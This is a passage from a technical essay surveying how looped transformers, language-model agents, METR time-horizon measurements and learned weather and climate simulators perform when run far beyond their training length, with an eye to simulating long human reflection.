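Overthinking can also come from a flaw in the step map that is too small to matter at the training length. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work this out mathematically for a simplified transformer that decides which points in a graph are connected. They trained it with three loops on separate paths of four points each. On paths of 16 points, it classified every pair of points correctly with six loops. With too few loops it missed connections between distant points, and with too many it reported connections between separate paths. They use the term *extrapolation window* for the range of loop counts that work.

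The lower end of the window depends on how far information has to travel along the graph. Each loop triples the number of steps the information has taken, from 27 after three loops to 729 after six. This works like repeated squaring, but merges three steps at a time instead of two. The information spreads like a random walk, so it needs many more steps to get from one point to another than the distance between them.

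The upper end depends on a compromise made in training. After three loops, the model's information about the training paths is still slightly incomplete. Training reduces the resulting error by mixing in a little of a uniform answer that treats all pairs alike. After t loops, the weight left on the real graph is

γ^((3^t − 1)/2),

where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose this weight is 99% after three loops. It is then about 75% after six and 8% after eight, by which point the uniform part dominates and separate paths look connected.

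More loops in training bring γ closer to 1 and widen the window. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, developers can use the training data alone to choose a number of test loops that solves much harder graphs. The guaranteed gain grows exponentially with the number of training loops beyond what the training graphs need. This is one of the few results that give a safe distance for extrapolation without any long labels. But it relies on knowing exactly what the trained block computes, and it covers only this task and a simplified form of attention. Training with six or eight loops also stalled from one of the starting points that Yang and colleagues tried.

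### Why extrapolation ends

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside two kinds of looped transformer to see what goes wrong on long problems. During training, the models were scored only on their final answers. In the main task, the model started from an entity and followed a list of up to 11 relations, much like the chains of facts above.

*MR-Loop*, which adds the input back at every loop, kept the current entity in one place and moved its attention along the list, one relation per loop. *DR-Loop*, which reads the input only once, passed the current entity from position to position along the list. Both methods still worked on lists a few relations longer than any in training.

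In MR-Loop, a longer prompt damaged the stored state. With prompts of 30 tokens, the model applied relations 12 to 19 correctly only 5.5% of the time. Replacing its stored state with the one it had at the same loop when given only the first 20 tokens raised accuracy to 84%. The step map still worked, but it was receiving a faulty state. The internal signal marking which relation to use next also fell to about a third of its usual strength by relation 23.

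DR-Loop's confidence in the right intermediate entity fell from 98% at step 5 to 71% at step 16. As in Zhou and colleagues' freezing test, its older states remained readable, but the model could no longer use them. The researchers could read the right entity from an old state 97% of the time, but the model's score for the correct next step had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a single fixed adjustment to the old state raised the score to 0.70.

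Neither model showed much ability to recover from mistakes. MR-Loop overwrites each entity with the next, so it has no earlier correct state to return to. If h(k) is the chance of a first error at step k, the chance of completing K steps without one is

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(K)).

When errors are rarely repaired, final accuracy is roughly the product of the accuracies of the individual steps. To simulate a century of thought in 880,000 one-hour steps with a 90% chance of no error, a model would need an error rate of about one in eight million per step. It would need far less precision to simulate a process that shrinks errors, such as repeatedly applying the rule x/2 + 3.

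### Right answers without the intended steps

Liang and colleagues also asked whether a model that succeeds on longer problems must carry out every step. In one of their tasks, each step multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. When M was 50, MR-Loop correctly answered problems longer than those in training, but the researchers could recover the early intermediate numbers only weakly, and the correct sequence became clear mainly near the end.

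Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and later by 5 erases the starting number, because 10 × 5 is 50, which equals 0. A model can therefore often ignore the early part of a long problem. This shortcut is rarely available when M is prime, because multiplying by anything except zero then keeps different numbers different. MR-Loop extrapolated for every non-prime M tested but for only one prime, 11, and its intermediate numbers were much easier to recover for 11. DR-Loop failed on all the primes.

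A model can succeed on processes longer than those in training partly because the early steps stop affecting the endpoint, so its success doesn't show that it has learned the process. For example, a model that predicts the conclusions people reach after years of reflection could do well on people whose early steps no longer mattered and still fail on people whose conclusions depended on something they read in the first year.

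### Tasks that settle and tasks that keep advancing

Some problems should end in a *fixed point*, a state that further loops leave unchanged, such as a solved sudoku. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, argues that we can trust a looped model for any number of loops only if it reaches a correct fixed point. The fixed point must attract nearby states, so that small errors die out, and it must depend on the problem, since a model that always settles on the same answer is useless.

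Labovich proves that, for almost all weight settings, a looped network that reads its input only once has isolated fixed points that are the same for every problem. The input can only determine which fixed point the network reaches. Adding the input back at every loop lets the fixed points vary with the problem, and rescaling the state after each loop makes stable settings easier to find in training.

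Experiments on sudoku, chess puzzles and running sums of bits mostly agreed with this. For the running sums, networks trained on 32 bits and were tested on 512. Every network that read its input only once scored zero on the test, while the best network that kept re-reading it solved almost every problem. Rescaling improved the best score by 13 points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. However, some models that met the conditions still failed on hard problems, and the theory doesn't establish how close to a fixed point a model must start to reach it.

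Other tasks have no fixed point to find. In Rule 30, for example, every loop must produce a new row. Kavuncu and Hafez found that adding the input back didn't help on this task, since the next row depends on the current row and not on the first, but that decay in the carried state did. Of 30 networks from six designs with such decay, 29 still got more than half of all rows exactly right after 1,000 steps, 83 times the training horizon.

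Two of those six designs scale the state with a method from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), whose models loop until their hidden state stops changing and then answer. The same scaling worked on Rule 30 because Kavuncu and Hafez trained the networks to advance one row per loop. Shrinking errors is useful in both kinds of task, but the network has to learn from training whether its state should stop changing.

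The Rule 30 networks learned from final rows alone, so intermediate labels aren't always necessary. Because training covered every length up to 12 steps, the final rows together showed what each of the first 12 loops should produce. Records of people's opinions after one hour, two hours, three hours and so on could serve a similar purpose. The comparison fails if people change how they think, because Rule 30 uses the same rule at every step.

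Swap-S₅ requires a model to do both, since the state must advance until the last move and then stay still. For the two questions about reflection, predicting people's views after exactly a century needs a model that keeps advancing, while predicting their settled views needs one that settles. A model built to settle would predict a settled view even for people who would never stop changing their minds.

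## Language models and agents on tasks longer than their training

A looped model repeats a learned step inside the network. Language models more often repeat steps by writing them out in text or by acting as *agents*, which carry out a task by using tools such as a code editor and reading the results. In the simplest theory of how they fail on long tasks, every step has the same chance p of being right. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t.

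To find the length at which the model succeeds with probability s, set p^t = s and take logarithms:

t = ln(s)/ln(p).

At s = 0.5, a model with p = 0.99 can do 69 steps and one with p = 0.999 can do 693. When errors are rare, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can make progress look slow, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on them. If the required success rate is 99% instead of 50%, the first model can do only one step and the second only ten.

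A model that can recover from its mistakes can do much better on long tasks than one that can't. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of getting back on. In the long run it is on track 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 91% of the time. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000. Errors can also be dependent, either because one mistake makes the next more likely or because the model can't do certain tasks at all.

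### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the theory on a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If the error rate were the same on every turn, it would have to be at least 4.5% to produce that result.

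Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in these large models. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. It may happen because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so earlier wrong answers make another wrong answer more likely.

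Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, did not have this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Their training with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. These models also drop their earlier thinking from the text, and they never referred back to earlier answers in the samples the researchers read. Removing the history also helped models that did not think first. Asking them to check their own answers helped, but did not solve the problem.

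Removing the history is safe here because the current total contains everything that matters, just as a short summary does in Sudoku. A simulation of a person's reflection would probably have to keep the mistakes in the text, along with the arguments the person remembers.

In another version of the task, the model received many words at once and had to give the total in a single turn. The score was the largest number of words at which it got at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 scored 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 432, Grok 4 scored 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 120. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,750 steps. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. These scores are from 2025, several model generations ago. The task is easier than its length suggests, because a model can add the numbers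 in any order.

### Task length in human time

Most real tasks can't be divided into a definite number of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, 2025) instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

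METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (L/h)^β),

where L is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

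The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long agents spend on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The measure also applies only to tasks whose parts depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour.

The estimates have become less precise as models have improved, because METR has few very long tasks. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

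METR released an update with longer tasks on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier intervals were so wide that the one-week estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

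The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

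None of these figures is an extrapolation factor, because a model that completes a week of work may have been trained on tasks of that length. METR points out that developers can train models on any task a computer can grade, and a computer can grade METR's own tasks.

The same measure gives a rough idea of how much models gain from working through a task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without written reasoning and put its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes. A 40-hour week is 80 times as long as half an hour, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Models are also quickly getting better at answering without written reasoning. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

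### Is the risk of failure constant?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is the p^t model with minutes in place of steps. Ord explained that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

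If Ord is right, every agent has a half-life, and measuring its success rate at one task length gives its success rate at every other. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take about 52 seconds.

A constant-risk model and METR's logistic curve can predict similar success rates on short tasks but different rates on long ones. The table uses a logistic curve with β = 1.

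| Task length | Success with constant risk | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 80% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% |

At ten times the horizon, the logistic curve predicts about 90 times as many successes as the other curve. To choose between the two, researchers need results on tasks that the agent rarely completes, and METR has few such results for the best models.

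Repeated attempts at the same task show that GPT-5's failures depend heavily on which task it gets, and much less on bad luck during an attempt. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on around a third of tasks, failed in all six on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would succeed in all six on only one task in 64, and fail in all six on another one in 64.

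Such differences between tasks also make average success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. Someone who had seen only the one-hour result and assumed a single half-life would predict 6% at ten hours.

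Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from constant risk in the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The difficulty of a task for AI hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Under constant risk, difficulty should increase substantially between 2 and 30 minutes, since an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on about 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of thirty-minute tasks. Fithian concludes that raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

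Some success rates fall faster with task length than a constant risk of failure would predict. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes and completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but none of those lasting two to four. Ord's model would predict about 35% at 90 minutes and 12% at three hours. The observed rates come from too few tasks to refute the model, and the post warns against drawing large conclusions from 14 samples.

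The shape of the curve may also be changing. If risk is constant, every agent's curve has the same shape on a logarithmic scale of task length, and only its horizontal position differs. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* notes that the slope has changed from one generation of models to the next and roughly caught up with the slope for people with Claude 4.5. The trend is noisy, but if it is real, one half-life is not enough to describe a model.

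I think Ord's model is a reasonable first guess for task lengths near those already measured. It is a poor basis for a forecast at a hundred times those lengths, because the answer then depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve where nobody has observed it.

Extrapolating to high reliability is just as hard. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly graded. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that even the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, because METR's method treats each task as having the typical difficulty for its length. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon by more than the easy ones raise it.

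### Tasks that call for judgment

Time horizons vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for software and maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. A long horizon on software is therefore weak evidence about how long a model could think usefully about a moral question.

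The November update included some tasks closer to that. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Developers find it harder to train models for such work because reinforcement learning needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success.

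Horizons measured in real workplaces are shorter as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work with METR-style horizons that Naam estimated from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could come from the estimates or from impossible tasks in the companies' data, as Naam discusses, but a factor of 33 would be hard to explain entirely in these ways.

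Reflection also involves other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. Most human projects that last for months require collaboration. METR gives the example of a three-year horizon, which could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. No task in the set includes a conversation with a person, so the measurements can't distinguish between these two meanings. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about a process in which people spend years changing one another's minds.

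### A million steps by voting

A system can complete much longer tasks if it corrects errors at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, which used a small, cheap language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. MAKER correctly made all 1,048,575 moves of the shortest solution.

MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the current position and the previous move, but nothing from earlier in the game. The system repeats each prompt until one answer leads every other by k votes. It discards any reply that is too long or badly formatted, since these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

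The mathematics resembles a gambling problem in which two players bet until one is k coins ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong move, the right move wins with probability

p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, a single vote per step would usually lead to an error within the first hundred moves. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million steps, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four reduces it to one in 96 million, and the chance of finishing rises to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a hundred times as long requires a lead about one vote larger.

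Voting only on the final answer is much less effective. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote on the totals in their running-sum task, models could add only slightly more numbers. Once most attempts contain an error, few of the final answers are right. Voting at every step removes errors before they can affect the next step. MAKER's short prompts also prevent self-conditioning, because the model never sees its earlier mistakes.

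The method depends on steps that someone can check. A computer can count votes only if correct answers look the same, and voting selects the correct answer only if it is the most common one at each step. Moves in the Tower of Hanoi meet both conditions, and the researchers could measure p in advance by comparing the model's moves with the known solution. If the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time on some step, adding votes makes that answer almost certain to win. GPT-5's failure on every attempt at some tasks suggests that such repeated errors are common.

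A person's next thought about a moral question has no such key. A hundred samples would rarely match, and even if a program grouped them by meaning, the most common thought might be only the most conventional one. People who change their minds after long reflection often do so because of a thought that most others in their position wouldn't have had.

### Training on short tasks to do long ones

Some developers try to get models to complete longer tasks by training them on short ones. In *h1* (2025), Motwani and colleagues joined simple school maths problems into chains, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer, and made the chains longer as it improved. Its accuracy also rose, by up to about a factor of two, on competition maths problems it had not trained on.

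Much of this gain comes from longer training tasks. The long chains needed no new human labels, because a program can work out the answer to a chain from the answers to its parts. But the model still learned from the outcomes of these chains, so its training horizon grew along with its ability. The improvement on competition problems is better described as transfer to a different kind of task, and it is hard to say how many times longer those problems are than the training chains.

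*e3* (2025), by Setlur and colleagues, comes closer to testing extrapolation. They trained a small model to try out and check different approaches in its written reasoning, with a limit on how much it could write. The model's accuracy kept rising when it was allowed about twice as much reasoning as in training. This is extrapolation, but only by a factor of about two, and it measures how long the model can usefully think about problems of much the same kind.

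The chaining method would be very useful for reflection, but it does not work there. The second week of a person's reflection starts from what they learned in the first, and a week recorded from someone else starts from that other person's beliefs. No program can compute where the joined weeks would have led, so we can't build a record of a century's thought from 5,200 records of a week's.

### Forecasting how a model's runs will end

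A model that can complete a long task may still be unable to predict how the task will end. A few researchers have started to train models to make such predictions. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) presents *Behavior Forecasters*, which predict what a reasoning model will do from a single record of its reasoning.

A forecaster starts as a copy of the model it will predict. It reads a prompt and the model's reasoning and answer, then makes its forecast in a single forward pass. One version predicts how often the model would give the same answer if run again. The other predicts how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. The training labels come from running the model ten times on each prompt and, for the second version, ten times on each shortened prompt as well.

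They tested this on maths problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same records, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Forecasters did worse if they started from random weights or if only their final layers were trained. So a record of a model's reasoning contains information about its behaviour that even strong language models don't pick up from reading it, and a copy of the model is a good starting point for training a forecaster to use that information.

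The forecasters also worked on held-out variants of a dataset without further training, but to work on a different dataset they needed up to 600 extra training steps with labels from that dataset.

The forecaster's task is also easier in one way than predicting an endpoint, because the forecaster sees a finished run with its answer and has to say whether other runs would agree. The equivalent for reflection would be to watch one person think for a century and then predict whether they would reach the same conclusion if they started over. Predicting the conclusion from the first week is a different problem. Researchers could study it in language models by showing a forecaster only the first tenth of each run, training the forecaster on runs of up to 2,000 tokens, and testing it on runs of 20,000, for which they can still generate the true endpoints.

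Levy and colleagues repeated their main comparison on a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, but left out the maths problems because the model's reasoning on those problems was too long for the team to generate the labels.

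## Weather, climate and fluid models run past their training window

A *learned simulator* is a neural network that predicts how a physical system changes over a short time. A weather model, for example, takes the winds, temperatures and humidity around the world and predicts them six hours or a day later. To forecast further ahead, its users run a rollout.

McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, present a simulator of the atmosphere that moves one day per step. They trained it on 70 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model, first to predict one day ahead and then to predict three days in a row. The training horizon is three days because they never scored its predictions further than that from the starting point. They then ran it for 1,000 years, or about 365,000 steps, which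 is about 120,000 times the training horizon.

Whether the model still works at that length depends on which of three things its users want to know. The *exact path* is the weather on each day. The *long-run statistics* are averages and frequencies, such as how often it rains in March. The *response to changed conditions* is how those statistics would differ if, say, the oceans were four degrees warmer. For reflection, the corresponding targets are what a particular person would conclude, how often similar people reach each conclusion, and how either would change in circumstances that nobody has recorded.

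### Chaos and Lyapunov time

A process is *chaotic* if tiny differences between two states grow exponentially until the states are no more alike than two picked at random. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e0, which grows at a rate r:

e(t) = e0 exp(rt).

If the forecast is useful until the error reaches E, it lasts for

t = ln(E/e0)/r.

If a small error grows exponentially at rate r, the *Lyapunov time* is 1/r, the time it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Halving the starting error lengthens the forecast by ln(2)/r, the time an error takes to double. The gain is the same whether the forecast was already accurate for a day or a month.

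*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. That doubling time corresponds to a Lyapunov time of 7.2 days. If the starting error can grow eightfold before the forecast is useless, the forecast lasts 15 days. Halving the starting error extends the forecast to 20 days, and making the error a thousand times smaller extends it to 65. A year-long forecast would need a starting error about 10²¹ times smaller.

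The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Each halving of the starting error then adds less forecast time than the one before. If successive halvings added 5 days, 2.5 days, 1.25 days and so on, even a nearly perfect measurement could never add more than 10 days, a limit known as the *butterfly effect* in the strict sense.

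A learned simulator also makes a small error at every step, and chaos magnifies these errors too, whereas the rule x/2 + 3 shrank them. The forecast of the path therefore eventually fails even if the starting state is exact.

### Skill by lead time

AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models at most lead times up to 15 days. They usually produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. Researchers score ensembles with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is lower when more of the forecast probability lies close to what happened.

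*Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports a better score than the physics ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. But such an advantage can shrink quickly as lead time increases. In *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026), the score for daily rainfall was 21% better than ECMWF's at one day but only 3% better at 15 days.

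Improvements in accuracy also add little lead time, as expected from the formula. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) improved on the previous version of Google's model by roughly 5% for upper-air conditions, which they estimate adds about six hours.

Beyond two weeks, forecasters mostly stop trying to predict individual days. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, trained a model on one-day and then three-day forecasts and used it to forecast 46 days ahead. Over weeks two to six, it matched ECMWF's physics model at predicting weekly averages. Even weekly averages are hard to predict. In a forecasting competition in autumn 2025, the rain forecasts of six government agencies for weeks three and four did worse than the average for the time of year, according to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026).

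### Testing the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a weather model trained on data up to 2015, to test whether better starting measurements could extend forecasts past two weeks. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they used gradient descent to adjust the starting state so that the forecast better matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average squared error at day ten by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%.

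Sixty-one forecasts used higher numerical precision and a starting state adjusted to fit 32 days of weather. They kept some skill for 33 days and met the usual standard for a practically useful forecast for 27.5 days. The adjusted starting state contained only 1.6% as many numbers as the weather data it was fitted to, so it could not simply have stored that weather.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search for better starting states used the weather that the model was supposed to predict. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, so much of the improvement came from offsetting GraphCast's own faults rather than correcting errors in the measurements.

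Errors may also grow too slowly inside a learned model. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the starting states of several AI weather models. In physics models, such changes grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, they grew much more slowly, at a rate that did not depend on the size of the change. So a long forecast from GraphCast is weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month.

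Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested the explanation on Lorenz 96, a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. In a model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Models trained on the full data reproduced the fast error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

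The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that moves 24 hours per step gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version that moves one hour per step did so for 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its errors have more chances to build up.

For reflection, this suggests that a model of how someone's opinion changes from week to week could outperform one that simulates every thought. That works if passing thoughts have a predictable average effect, but not if a single thought can change the conclusion.

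### A thousand years of simulated weather

A simulator can produce the right climate even though none can predict whether it will rain on a given day 300 years from now. *ACE2* (2024) showed that a model trained on ERA5 could reproduce decades of climate statistics. Its successor, ACE2.5-ERA5, stayed stable for 1,000 years, during which the average amount of water in the air drifted by less than 0.2%. McGibbon and colleagues trained four copies from different random starts, and all four were stable.

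A ten-year run, compared with a decade held out of training, had a typical error of about 0.2°C in a location's average temperature and 0.34 mm a day in average rainfall. In runs that started in 1940, the global temperature followed the observed warming to within 0.05°C.

However, the model was given the sea surface temperature, sea ice extent, sunlight and carbon dioxide level at each step, so it didn't have to predict them. In the thousand-year run, these inputs repeated the same average year. Because the ocean covers most of the planet and strongly affects the air above it, they kept the model close to conditions in its training data. The equivalent for reflection would be to simulate someone for a thousand years while they lived through the same year over and over.

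Models that forecast well over days sometimes produced poor statistics over years. In 15-day forecasts, the spread of ACE2.5-ERA5's ensemble matched its error to within 4% from day three onward. Over decades, however, the model varied too little from year to year, and the real global temperature often fell outside the range of its runs. Longer training would have improved the weather forecasts, but it made the long-run climate worse in some copies of the model. Predicting the change in the weather instead of the new state also improved short forecasts but often led to large long-run biases.

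As with the cubic curve, a model with a smaller error over a short stretch can also be the worse one over the long run. At day five, a single ACE2.5-ERA5 forecast had an error of 63 metres in the height of a standard pressure level, compared with 40 metres for the older ACE2-ERA5. Yet the newer model had more realistic rain and a smaller bias in average rainfall. The older model's day-five error was smaller partly because it predicted something close to the average of the possible outcomes, which keeps the error low but doesn't look like a real day's weather.

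### Why rollouts drift or blow up

A simulator receives real states as inputs during most of its training, but in a rollout it receives its own slightly faulty predictions. *DiffusionRollout* (2026) calls this mismatch *exposure bias*, and it resembles self-conditioning in language models.

These errors can compound. If each step magnifies small errors by 5%, they grow about 17,000-fold over 200 steps, and the simulation soon produces impossible values. If each step shrinks them by 5%, they almost vanish, but so does real detail, such as a sharp weather front. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) describes these failures, blow-up and over-smoothing, as the two extremes such models tend to fall into. Its method limits magnification more strictly in some places than in others, which kept fluid simulations stable for 200 steps without smoothing away abrupt changes.

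A weather simulator can't shrink every error, because the real atmosphere magnifies small differences. Like the networks that followed Rule 30, it has to return to the set of realistic states without settling into one of them.

Models often start to lose fine detail because of how developers score them. Suppose a storm could pass either north or south of a city. A model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting weak rain in both places, although no real storm looks like that. The model then takes its own forecasts as input, and after many steps its inputs no longer resemble anything in the training data. ACE2-ERA5, an earlier model trained this way, kept 36% of the real variation in rainfall at the smallest scales. ACE2.5-ERA5 draws one of the possible outcomes at random and keeps 86%.

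Researchers have several ways to keep a rollout realistic:

- **Multi-step training** scores the model after it has used its own predictions as inputs. As *Machine-learned spectral PDE solvers for fluids and plasmas* (2026) explains, this directly penalizes a model that fits each short interval but drifts when run forward. The benefit may run out quickly, however. Schloer and colleagues found that training over more than three steps did not improve their forecasts, and the calculations that adjust the weights become unstable over long sequences.
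- **Added noise** makes the training inputs slightly wrong while the target stays correct, so the model learns to undo small errors. *PDESpectralRefiner* (2025) traces this approach to work from 2020 and 2021. A related method from 2022, the *pushforward trick*, uses the model's own predictions as the faulty inputs.
- **Refinement** improves a first guess in several passes. In each pass, the model receives a slightly noisy version of its prediction and learns to remove the noise. Because the noise is small, the model has to get faint details right as well as large ones.
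- **Conservation laws** fix quantities that physics says cannot change. After each step, the ACE models correct the total mass of dry air and balance the moisture budget. A step that added 0.001% to the mass of the air would be hard to notice in a three-day test, but after 365,000 steps it would have multiplied the mass by 38.

McGibbon and colleagues also preserved fine detail by scoring the model on how well its predictions matched real weather at every spatial scale, from continents down to the smallest features its grid can represent. When they removed this part of the score, the model produced too much small-scale noise, which spread through the whole simulation. The typical error in average temperature rose from 0.20°C to 0.94°C.

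Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Target, Different Origins*, use the constraint that a forecast for Friday should be the same whether the simulator starts from Monday's true state or Tuesday's. Training the model's internal states to agree in this way made its predictions more accurate on several fluid problems.

Some of these remedies could carry over to a simulated thinker. For example, developers could add small errors to the record of someone's views and train the model to continue correctly despite them. But the strongest of these checks relies on a quantity that stays constant, as the mass of the air does, and nobody knows of such a quantity in human thought.

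### Forecasting by copying

Each model described so far simulates one system. A *foundation model* for time series trains on many systems and then forecasts a new one from a short record, called the *context*, without further training. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) trained such a model on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems. The model could forecast chaotic systems that were not in its training data, as well as some real experimental measurements.

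Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, found that Chronos, one such model, often forecasts a new system by finding an earlier stretch of the record that resembles the most recent one and copying what came next. This is much simpler than working out the rule behind the system.

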